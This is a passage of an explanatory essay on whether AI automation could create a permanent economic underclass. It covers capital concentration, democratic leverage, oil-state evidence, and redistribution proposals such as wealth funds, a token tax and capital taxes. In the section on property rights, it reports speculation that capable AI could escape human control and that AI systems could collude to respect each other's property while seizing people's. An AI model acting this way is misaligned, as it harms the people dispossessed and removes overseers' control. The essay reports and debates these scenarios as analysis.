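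Open-weight models would shorten any such lag. Leicht expected Chinese companies to stop releasing their models openly, but the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro had not stopped by November 2026. His argument is more convincing for fields such as financial trading, where having a slightly worse model than a rival can mean losing.

He also says that people on the periphery would keep getting richer, but more slowly than Americans. The periphery he describes would therefore be weak and dependent, but not poor. The underclass claim fits the poorest countries better, since they could lose their main way out of poverty before escaping it.

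### What has broken up fortunes before

An irreversible division would be new. By Piketty's estimates, the richest 1 percent in France owned about 60 percent of the country's wealth just before the First World War and about 20 percent by the 1970s. War, inflation and heavy taxes caused much of the decline. Heirs have also spent their inheritances, and new companies have ruined old ones.

Trammell and Patel think AI could weaken most of these forces. It might prevent wars by making the world more stable. Wealthy people could put their money in trusts that stop their descendants from spending it, and AI systems might follow these instructions more reliably than human trustees. New companies would keep appearing, but if AI ran them, the profits would go to whoever owned the AI, not to founders who started with no money.

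Each of these is a guess, and an earlier version of the one about trusts did not last. English law once let landowners tie up an estate so that no heir could sell it. Most Western countries abolished that arrangement one or two centuries ago, and legislators could do the same to trusts that AI runs. New companies also still create fortunes quickly. Anthropic, for example, dates only from 2021. That would stop only if AI replaced founders as well as employees.

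Even with all these forces gone, the owners would not be a fixed class. Suppose investors can repeatedly make a bet that doubles their stake 60 percent of the time and loses it otherwise. Those who bet everything each time are ruined at their first loss, and those who bet only 1 percent of their wealth fall behind. In the long run, those who bet 20 percent will almost certainly end up richest. Trammell and Patel use the general version of this calculation, called the Kelly rule, to argue that wealth would eventually belong to the owners who started richest, saved most and took about the right amount of risk. The other owners and their heirs would fall steadily further behind, and those who spent too much would end up owning nothing.

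### If present property rights do not last

All of this assumes that shares owned in 2026 will still be honored after AI can do everything. Ben Thompson of Stratechery, quoted in *Dos Capital*, finds it odd that AI would become so capable and yet remain under human control and "governed by property laws as commonly understood in 2025." He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such an AI. If they kept control, he would expect abundance to change ideas about property considerably.

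Mowshowitz adds that AI systems might own property themselves. Trammell and Patel count charitable trusts among the future owners of capital, but leave out AI. In his view, if the law lets AI systems hold property, they will be the best investors and will eventually own nearly everything. If the law forbids it, they will find it hard to do business on anyone's behalf. Mowshowitz also thinks AI systems could agree to respect each other's property while taking people's, as has often happened to groups that had wealth but no power.

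Capital owners might lose their position even if nobody takes their property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that humanity could live off its investments in an AI economy, but that competition makes this unlikely by default. A reader's comment under Trammell and Patel's essay summarizes the reasoning: fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, AI investors see their value first, and humans keep shares in whatever the new capital replaces. Milanović also expects AI to make some existing capital worthless and ruin its owners. Saint-Paul's *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models an economy where automation can also hurt owners by depriving them of customers, because mass production depends on a large middle class that can afford the goods.

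The software engineer Fernando Borretti thinks governments would seize the owners' property. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, he imagines AI doing all the work, a government with a monopoly on force, and a small group of owners in between who contribute nothing. If the government wanted their factories in a war, the owners would have only legal documents to stop it. Seizing property usually hurts a government later, because people stop investing and working hard. An obedient AI would work just as hard for its new owner, so the government would avoid that harm.

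This is a good reason to doubt that property would protect its owners indefinitely, but a weaker basis for predicting that it would fail. Borretti admits that his case depends on rich people having little political power, and they may have a lot of it. They may also control the AI systems that a government would need to act against them. His argument and Mowshowitz's also apply only once AI does nearly all work, so shares could still protect their owners very well for decades before then.

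If the owners did lose everything, people who already had nothing would not necessarily gain. A laid-off paralegal would be no better off if the army took over a billionaire's data centers, unless the government shared what the data centers produced.

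## Whether people whose work is not needed keep political power

The fifth premise is that politics would not correct the outcome, even though people in a democracy who lost their jobs to AI could elect a government that taxed the owners and shared the money. The main argument for this premise is that voters have political power because powerful people need their work, so anyone whose work lost its value would eventually lose that power too.

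Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that the balance of power in a democracy "is premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value." In his January 2026 essay, he worried that a few people could become rich enough to control government policy while everyone else had no economic leverage against them. He thought this was already starting to happen.

### The economic leverage argument

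The argument has three steps:

1. Governments and employers give ordinary people rights, services and decent pay largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI will do what those people do, so governments and employers will no longer need most of them.
3. Nothing else is strong enough to make governments and employers keep providing these things, so they will eventually stop.

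*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that powerful organizations care about people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten a leader's hold on power, by voting or revolting.

Governments have a financial reason to fund schools when education raises future tax revenue by more than it costs. If a government spends $200,000 on educating a child, and the education raises the child's lifetime earnings by $800,000, a 30 percent tax brings in an extra $240,000, a gain of $40,000. If AI cuts the increase in earnings to $200,000, the tax brings in only $60,000 and the government loses $140,000. Drago and Laine use this reasoning against people who expect teaching to remain a human job. Parents may still want human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to pay them.

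*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the whole state, and its account does not depend on anyone plotting to seize power. It distinguishes the control people exercise on purpose, for instance by voting, from the control they have because institutions cannot run without them. Soldiers, for example, can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials use their own judgment when they apply a law. If AI did these jobs, elections could continue while this second kind of control disappeared, and better surveillance might let a government stop protests before they began.

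They also explain why people might see this coming and still fail to prevent it. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit to influence policy and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Governments would also be under pressure to replace people, because a country that insisted on human officers and officials might fall behind its rivals.

Writers who share this worry disagree about how likely it is to come true. Drago and Laine treat it as the default outcome. Kulveit and colleagues call it a substantial risk and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, unlikely but very damaging.

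### Why rulers gave people the vote

The first step is a claim about history, and the best-known theory behind it comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that elites who held all the political power gave some of it away because they feared revolution. Poor people can sometimes organize well enough to threaten one, but the threat soon fades. If the rich only promise to share their wealth, they can break the promise once the threat has passed, and the poor know it. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because the poor can then set taxes themselves in later years. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, cites a remark attributed to Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British vote in 1832, that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution."

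This theory supports the leverage argument less than people often assume. In the theory, workers win the vote because they can revolt, not because employers need them, although crowded factories and cities made it easier to organize. The vote is valuable to them because it outlasts the threat of revolt, so people who could no longer revolt would still have it until somebody took it away. But Acemoglu and Robinson also give elites a motive for taking it away. The more unequal a country is, the more a poor majority stands to gain from taxing the rich, and the more the rich stand to gain from a coup. If AI sent most income to a few owners, that motive would grow.

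Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Gun ownership is a poor test, however, since strikers can shut down a country without weapons. He finds more support for the idea that democracy spread because rulers needed mass armies. Most European countries that gave everyone the vote did so around major wars, when governments were asking people to risk their lives and pay higher taxes. Employers' need for educated workers may also have helped, but von Knebel points out that the benefits of schooling take decades to appear and that any single factory owner would have gained little from it.

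The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971 and ended the draft in 1973, but young people kept the vote. So a right can outlast the need that helped create it. The government still needed those young people as workers and taxpayers, though, and AI might remove every such need at once.

Economic leverage doesn't guarantee democracy either. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, when all of them still depended on human workers.

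Owners might also not need to abolish elections. The political scientist Carles Boix, whose work von Knebel draws on, argues that rich people fear democracy less when they can move their wealth abroad, because a government that taxes them too heavily will drive the wealth away. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital more mobile, since a factory that needs no skilled workers can go almost anywhere. People might then keep the vote but get little from it. This resembles the milder scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which elections continue but decide less and less.

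### What oil states can show

Oil states are the closest existing test of the argument, because their governments, unlike those of most rich countries, can pay many of their bills without taxing people's work. The lawyer and designer Butterick reports in *Extinction-level capitalism* that the US government got 48 percent of its revenue from income taxes and 36 percent from payroll taxes in 2023. Some of that income tax falls on investments rather than wages. In 2022, corporate taxes provided only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine expect governments to rely increasingly on taxes from AI companies and then to neglect their people, as many oil-rich governments do. Economists call the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly the resource curse.

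The political scientist Michael Ross found support for this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), which compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He suggested that oil money let their rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark mixes the effect of oil with the other differences between them. Many oil autocracies were already autocracies before anyone found oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with some records going back to the 19th century, and found that growing dependence on resources did not make countries less democratic.

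Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long time span hid a change in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments took over the industry that decade. After that, oil wealth did make autocracies less likely to become democracies.

The dispute is not fully settled, but there is better evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it destroys established democracies. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This matters for AI because the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, was a democracy long before it had any AI companies.

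Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the curse. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades when it found oil, and it put the money into a public fund now worth about $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine reply that few countries are governed so well. They also suggest a warning sign that the curse is taking hold, which is that a government's revenue starts to look like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. But Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and Congo gets about a third from mining, yet Norway is among the best places in the world to live, while nearly three-quarters of Congo's people live on less than $2.15 a day. Congo is much poorer in other ways too, but the warning sign is not much use if it applies equally to both countries.

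Norway is also weaker evidence for the optimists than they tend to think. If oil provides 30 percent of the government's revenue, much of the other 70 percent comes from people who work. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall fairly, but its government has always needed its workers.

Some autocracies with similar resources have also treated their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers like Oman's built welfare states, even though they did not need their people's taxes,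 because they faced a credible threat of revolt.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones. This is the main way AI could be worse than oil. A ruler living on oil still needs people to serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks, and AI might do those jobs. Oil, unlike AI, also runs out, so rulers who depend on it have a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

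In other ways the comparison is more encouraging. Profits from AI go first to private companies, so a government can fund itself from them only by taxing those companies. Without such taxes, mass unemployment would shrink its revenue, as Butterick says, and give it a strong reason to want people in jobs. Taxing the companies would give it the money to support people without jobs. A government would therefore become able to support its workers at about the same time as it stopped depending on them for revenue, and the outcome would depend on who controlled the government.

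### Laws, votes and pensioners

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that people who make this kind of argument treat ownership as the only thing that matters and ignore law and institutions. Ownership depends on both. A billionaire owns a data center because courts and police will enforce the claim, and the government that runs them can also tax the building, regulate it or break up the company. The law article *How to Count AIs* (2026) responds similarly to worries about gradual disempowerment. It argues that people will still be able to vote and elect representatives, who could ban AI from critical sectors or let AI-run companies grow only as they proved trustworthy.

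Krier's objection works against the third step, which assumes that only economic need restrains powerful people. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about the institutions themselves. A court's ruling matters only if officials carry it out, and if AI replaced those officials, whoever controlled the AI could ignore the court. Krier has taken this danger seriously too, in a paper he wrote with Justin Bullock and Samuel Hammond. Drago and Laine borrow from it the idea of a "Despotic Leviathan," a state that AI makes powerful enough to dominate its people.

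Pensioners are the most obvious counterexample to the leverage argument. Most no longer work, and few employers need them, yet politicians in rich democracies are afraid to cut their benefits. Social Security, which mainly pays pensions, takes up about a fifth of US federal spending. A government that considered only its finances, as in the school example, would have stopped paying pensioners long ago. They still get this money because they are numerous and vote at higher rates than the young.

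However, pensioners have advantages that displaced workers might lack. Most paid into the system for decades, so other voters think they have earned their pensions. Nearly everyone also expects to be old one day and has parents who already are. Working-age people without jobs are a closer comparison, and voters have been much less generous to them. In the 1980s, many American writers used "underclass" for people they blamed for their own poverty. Voters might judge the unemployed less harshly if AI had put half the country out of work, since the unemployed would then include their friends and children. A smaller group, such as the people of "lower intellectual ability" Amodei worries about, could be easier to ignore because everyone else would outvote them.

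Pensioners therefore show that people can have a lot of power without working, as long as elections decide who governs. But today's pensioners live among workers whom the government still needs, so we can't infer from their example whether elections would still decide who governs in a country that needed hardly anyone's work.

### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation. In reply to the view that political power follows economic power, they argue that people can also have power because they can destroy things. This ability might be widespread even when the ability to do useful work is not. They worry that AI could help many more people do great damage, for example by making biological weapons. They suggest that a society could, with some imagination, find a less dangerous way to give everyone enough power to demand a say in its laws, and they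 don't recommend blackmail. They compare this to fitness, which people used to get from physical work and now get from going to the gym.

Trammell and Patel do not say what the political equivalent of a gym would be. Disruption is hard to use as a source of power. A strike hurts an employer because the work stops, but it does nothing if machines are doing the work. Sabotage would hurt, but it would also give the government a reason for more surveillance that the public would support. Erik Olin Wright thought disruption was the only power held by the underclass he described, and it did not get those people out of poverty. Trammell and Patel also acknowledge that a state with a robot army could put down a revolution without any popular support.

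Control of the army is especially important because soldiers who can refuse orders give ordinary people some protection. Amodei says his main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He wants oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive. If several independent groups had to approve an order, ordinary people would keep some of that protection.

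### People who fight back early

A sociological objection to this argument is that people will resist before they become powerless. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition, in which every feedback loop makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, much as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The expectation of mass job loss could therefore cause a major political conflict before AI can cause the job loss.

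Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic and political pressures would overwhelm resistance. But Jedlička is right that they say little about what angry people might achieve while they still have jobs, votes and the ability to strike. American politics in 2026 provides some early evidence of this.

On February 25, 2026, the Democratic pollster David Shor told a room of AI workers and activists in San Francisco that 79 percent of voters worried that the government had no plan to protect workers, and that 72 percent were concerned about AI driving down wages for people like them. Sun, who was there, reports that the event was also a fundraiser for a campaign to make Democrats run on AI and jobs. Shor had a reason to choose striking numbers, and asking people whether something worries them tends to produce a high figure. Still, most Americans had not lost a job to AI, so such widespread worry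 is what Jedlička would expect. Among Republicans, Steve Bannon, a senior official in Donald Trump's first term, told Axios in 2025 that AI's effect on jobs would be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign.

Technology billionaires have also proposed their own plans for sharing the wealth, hoping to head off a revolt against them, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* in May 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the pitchforks had already arrived. In January, Amodei had warned other billionaires that if they did not support a well-designed tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob." This is close to Earl Grey's reasoning, and it suggests that some of the richest people in the industry still think the public can hurt them.

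Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that the public should be wary of such offers, because a promise made while people are angry may not outlast their anger. People who expect to lose their leverage would do better to demand something hard to take back, such as shares they own or seats on the bodies that control AI.

### Voters and AI money

AI companies and their executives also spend money on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It opposes strict regulation of AI, and its funders include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Sun reports that by the spring of 2026 the group had spent more than $2 million on advertisements against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. Bores had introduced a bill to set safety rules for large AI developers and wanted to tax AI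 to fund direct payments to Americans.

Anthropic was on the other side and had given $20 million to a political group that backed Bores. Because AI money supported both sides, the race was a poor test of whether voters can prevail against money. It does show that the industry is politically divided. Voters are more likely to get their way when rich companies disagree, so voters' political power depends partly on whether several AI companies survive.

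These sums are tiny for the industry. Shor put spending on AI at $700 billion a year, and at that rate Anthropic's $20 million would last 15 minutes. AI companies could easily spend a hundred times as much on politics if they thought it would work. But they spend the money on persuading voters, which they would have no reason to do if votes had stopped mattering.

Companies can also influence a government that depends on them for growth. Sun cites a St. Louis Fed analysis that found AI-related investment accounted for 39 percent of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. A president who wants a strong economy therefore has a reason to avoid slowing the industry, whatever voters think of it. Amodei says this dependence already makes the government hostile to regulation and makes technology companies reluctant to criticize the government.

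The midterm elections of November 2026 cannot show whether voters can overcome AI money in politics, because people choose candidates for many other reasons. A vote for the Democrats was also not a vote for a single policy on AI wealth, because Senator Warren called in May for new taxes on wealth and data centers, while Newsom opposed a proposed tax on California's billionaires. And the United States did not have mass unemployment in 2026, so most people who wanted to work still had the economic leverage that Amodei fears they will lose.

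## Whether redistribution could prevent an underclass

The United States has about 270 million adults and a national income of about $27 trillion, or about $100,000 per adult. Paying every adult $20,000 a year, somewhat more than the official poverty line for a person living alone, would cost $5.4 trillion. That is a fifth of national income and about as much as the federal government collects in total taxes.

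The same payment would be a much smaller burden in a richer economy. In the table, the number of adults and total pay (about $15 trillion) stay constant, and all the growth goes to owners of capital, which is roughly what pessimists expect.

| | National income | Cost as a share of national income | Cost as a share of owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $27 trillion | 20% | 45% |
| Output doubles | $54 trillion | 10% | 14% |
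| Output grows fivefold | $135 trillion | 4% | 4.5% |

These totals exaggerate how much money would change hands. If a flat 20 percent income tax paid for the plan today, someone with an income of $100,000 would pay $20,000 and get the same amount back. Someone with $50,000 would gain a net $10,000, and someone with no income would gain $20,000.

However, the cost falls only if the payment stays at $20,000. If voters wanted the payment to keep up with average incomes, it would take a fifth of national income forever. A fixed payment might also buy less housing if land becomes as expensive as Altman expects.

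The United States could afford to keep people out of poverty now, with much higher taxes, and could do it easily in the economy that pessimists describe. Whether Congress would enact such a plan, and whether later politicians would keep it, are separate questions.

### Cash, shares and jobs

The simplest design is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no means test or work requirement. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, "a significant fraction of the labor force" will probably need long-term income support. He suggested funding a UBI by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. A UBI would not give people any assets, so they would depend on each year's government budget.

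Other designs give the public shares. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies, paid in shares, and on the value of private land, paid in dollars. Every adult citizen would get an equal portion of both. He valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, so the tax would have raised up to $2 trillion, or $8,000 per adult, at 2021 values. He expected both values to roughly double within ten years and estimated that the payment would then be $13,500 per adult, after allowing for the tax's own effect on those values.

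Shares are harder for a government to take back once people own them, but people can sell them. In 1992, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. Trammell and Patel suggest that a fully automated economy might need a limit on how fast people can spend their assets, so that poor people could not use up what they and their heirs would have to live on.

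A public wealth fund avoids this problem by holding the shares itself and paying citizens only the returns. To replace wages, the fund would have to be very large. If it paid out 5 percent of its value each year, giving every adult $20,000 a year would require $108 trillion, which is more than all the companies on American stock exchanges are worth.

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, and Tech Policy Press calls the proposal a "policymercial." The Decoder reports that the fund would invest in AI companies and the broader economy and pay the returns directly to citizens, but that the proposal doesn't explain where the money would come from. This is a strange omission, because OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) warns that "incremental policy updates won't be enough."

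Altman has since suggested that his company, OpenAI, donate shares to such a fund. He proposed a 5 percent stake and wanted every leading AI company to do the same, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a critical blog post. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June, according to *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026). Five percent of that is $42.5 billion, or $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5 percent a year, each would get about $6 annually.

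Senator Bernie Sanders wants a compulsory stake ten times as large. His bill, introduced on June 18, 2026, would take half the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Large companies would have to separate their AI business from their other businesses. His press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5 percent payout would give everyone more than $1,000 a year.

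The fund seems unlikely to be able to make such payments soon. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its stock, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Anthropic would need about 15 times its recent adjusted profit to pay out 5 percent of its December market value.

The fund would also hold shares in the wrong companies if competition passed the gains from AI to everyone else. In Goldstein and Salib's imagined 2045, the four leading AI companies together earn only $400 billion. Half of that would come to less than $600 for each person in America today. OpenAI's version is better in this respect because it would own shares across the whole economy.

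Sanders also wants the public to control the companies. Seven people, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions that threatened many jobs. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that this would give the government great power over AI companies and a reason never to let them fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could rescue the companies with other money, and voters who relied on the payments might demand it.

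Worker ownership is an older idea. The lawyer Louis Kelso, who created the American employee stock ownership plan in the 1950s, argued that workers needed to own capital because machines were doing more and more of the production. In the earlier example, an insurer saved $9 million a year by replacing claims staff who together earned $10 million. If those workers had owned the whole company and competition had not forced it to cut prices, they would have kept $9 million of that income. With a more realistic stake of 10 percent, they would have kept $900,000. Worker ownership also gives nothing to young people whom no company has hired.

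The last design is to pay people to do useful work, such as the teaching and nursing that Jack Clark wants to pay for. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would pay for jobs in child care, elder care, housing and infrastructure. AI companies would owe 2 percent of the value of the tokens their models process or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more, and the rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent.

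At the starting rate of 3 percent, the tax would raise about $3.5 billion a year from OpenAI and Anthropic, which together take in about $117 billion. If each job cost $60,000 a year, this would pay for just under 60,000 jobs, while McKinsey estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupations. Other companies would pay too, but supporting millions of jobs would take a far higher rate or a much larger AI industry.

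### Who has put it into a bill

Members of Congress have introduced many bills about AI and jobs, but few would move much money to people without work. Besides Sanders's bill, the main ones are:

- **The token tax.** Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, all Democrats, introduced it in August 2026. Common Dreams calls it the AI Tax and Work Protection Act.
- **Longer unemployment benefits.** Senator Ron Wyden introduced this bill in October with three other Democrats, Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that people could collect benefits for 52 weeks, up from the usual maximum of 26, once unemployment reached 8.5 percent.
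- **A trust fund for workers.** Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat, introduced it in September. According to Sen. Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), the companies that benefit most from AI would pay for it.

Wyden's bill would help in a recession but is poorly suited to a permanent loss of work. Benefits would run out after a year, and if discouraged people stopped looking for jobs, the official unemployment rate might never reach the bill's 8.5 percent threshold.

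The bills with Republican sponsors that Osmonbekov lists are much more modest. Some would track layoffs caused by AI, and others would study retraining or would give employers a tax credit for training. But some prominent Republicans want more. President Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public," and Nolan reports that Steve Bannon wanted the government to force AI companies to hand over half their equity.

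AI executives have supported redistribution more clearly in essays than in Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they backed the proposed taxes or public ownership. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that Trump's remarks surprised Anthropic and that the company was not discussing a stake with his administration.

The public seems more willing. In June 2026, the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults about making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 69 percent supported the idea, including 82 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans. Among other respondents, chosen at random to see a version that named Sanders, support was 64 percent overall and 48 percent among Republicans.

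The survey figure probably overstates the support a real bill would get. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* mentions the effects of survey wording and objections about property rights and lost investment, which opponents would repeat throughout a campaign. Still, majority support for taking half of an industry is remarkable in the United States, and it suggests that public opinion is not the main obstacle.

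Roll Call judged Sanders's bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The harder problem, described in the previous section, is whether voters could still demand redistribution after losing their economic leverage.

### What people do with the money

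OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund, ran the best American trial of regular cash payments. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate household incomes in Texas and Illinois. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison.

The first results, published in 2024, showed that the larger payments made people work slightly less. Labor market participation was 2 percentage points lower than in the comparison group, and people worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week. Not counting the payments, they earned about $1,500 less a year, or 13 cents less for each extra dollar they received. They mostly used the time for leisure, and they did not find better jobs.

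Recipients spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, mainly on food, rent and transportation, and they gave more help to others. Their stress and access to food improved a lot in the first year, but these gains then faded. Recipients went to hospitals and emergency departments more often, but their physical health did not improve.

This is good evidence that most people with a modest guaranteed income keep working, and fairly disappointing evidence about what else the money does. It says much less about life after AI:

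- The participants could still find jobs, so the trial measured how many chose to work less, not how people live when nobody will hire them.
- They knew the payments would end after three years, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs.
- Most of their neighbors got nothing, so the trial could not show what happens to rents, wages or attitudes to work when everyone is paid.
- The money came from donors. A national program would also have to tax people, which could change how much they work and invest.

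Alaska avoids some of these problems. It has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, with no planned end. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states. The dividend did not reduce the share of people with jobs, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that some people worked less, but that spending from the dividend created jobs for others. The payment is far too small to live on, so a larger one could have a very different effect.

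Alaska is more useful as evidence about whether payments last. In 2016, when the state was short of money, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators had to approve the money annually, so no formula guaranteed it. The bill summary *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the fund at over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000. The first dividend was also $1,000, which bought more than three times as much at the time.

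Alaska's popular payment to residents survived for more than four decades but lost most of its value, partly because it had to compete with schools and other public spending. Alaskans could make up the difference from wages, which people living entirely on such a payment would not have. Those people would, however, have a much stronger reason to vote for candidates who protected it.

### Whether taxing capital would work

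If owners of capital received most of the income, they would have to supply most of the money for redistribution. Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They think full automation would make redistribution easier in one way, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. Many people also see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

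Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth. If capital earns 20 percent a year and owners reinvest all of the return, they have about six times as much after ten years. If a tax takes a quarter of the return and the government spends the money, they have only about four times as much. To limit this harm, Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily. About half of what people leave behind is money they had saved for years they did not live to see, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving.

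Capital could also move abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. Existing factories stay where they are, but all new investment goes to the country with the lower tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year, that country has twice as much capital as the other after around a decade. At 100 percent, it happens within a year. Some robot factories might operate at sea or in space, outside any country's tax system.

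International agreement would solve this, but automation might make agreement harder. Today's tax havens have small economies, so larger countries can punish them easily. If capital could produce growth by itself, a haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel describe their hope for a lasting agreement as "tenuous," which is a serious weakness in a plan they consider almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

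Land cannot move, so they would tax it and other natural resources more heavily than machines. But income from natural resources is only about 5 percent of world income. If the American share is similar, taxing away all of that income would raise about $5,000 per adult, a quarter of the payment at the start of this section.

Albrecht argues that even a perfectly coordinated global tax would hurt workers as long as their labor still mattered. If a tax pushes the return on capital below what savers want, they spend their money instead of investing it, until capital becomes scarce enough for its return to recover. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

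The table applies this to the earlier economy, where the elasticity of substitution is 2, savers want a return of 4 percent a year and depreciation is 5 percent. The government takes a quarter of the return after depreciation. The figures show where the economy eventually settles.

| Per worker | No tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $1.43 million | $768,000 |
| Output | $217,000 | $154,000 |
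| Pay | $88,400 | $74,400 |
| Tax revenue | None | $10,200 |
| Pay plus tax revenue | $88,400 | $84,600 |

Even if workers received all the tax revenue, they would be nearly $4,000 a year worse off. Albrecht adds that taxing capital shrinks the capital stock more when machines can easily replace people. The tax Trammell and Patel propose would therefore do more economic harm under the same conditions that make them worry about inequality.

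The result depends on savers demanding the same return however rich they become. Albrecht calls this a reasonable benchmark but not a deep truth. If very rich people kept investing for a lower return, perhaps because they already have more than they can spend, owners would bear more of the tax. Capital would also take many years to shrink that far, and the government could collect much more in the meantime.

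More importantly, his argument is about people with jobs. Someone who can't get a job loses nothing when wages fall, and gains from any payment the tax funds. A capital tax could protect a jobless minority while leaving the average person poorer if most people still work. If hardly anyone works, lower wages are no longer a reason to avoid the tax, but slower growth still is.

Sanders's stock tax raises a similar problem despite being a one-time tax. It would apply to new AI companies once they became large enough, so anyone founding or funding one would expect to lose half of it. Investors would then back only companies they expected to be worth about twice as much as they would require without the tax.

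Governments could tax consumption instead, an option Albrecht credits to the economist Basil Halperin. An owner who moved a factory abroad would still pay the tax when buying a house or a yacht at home. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, returned as an equal payment to everyone, would not discourage saving, but they object that it would let ownership become ever more concentrated. That concentration matters for political power, but the payment could keep people out of poverty even while the richest families pulled further ahead.

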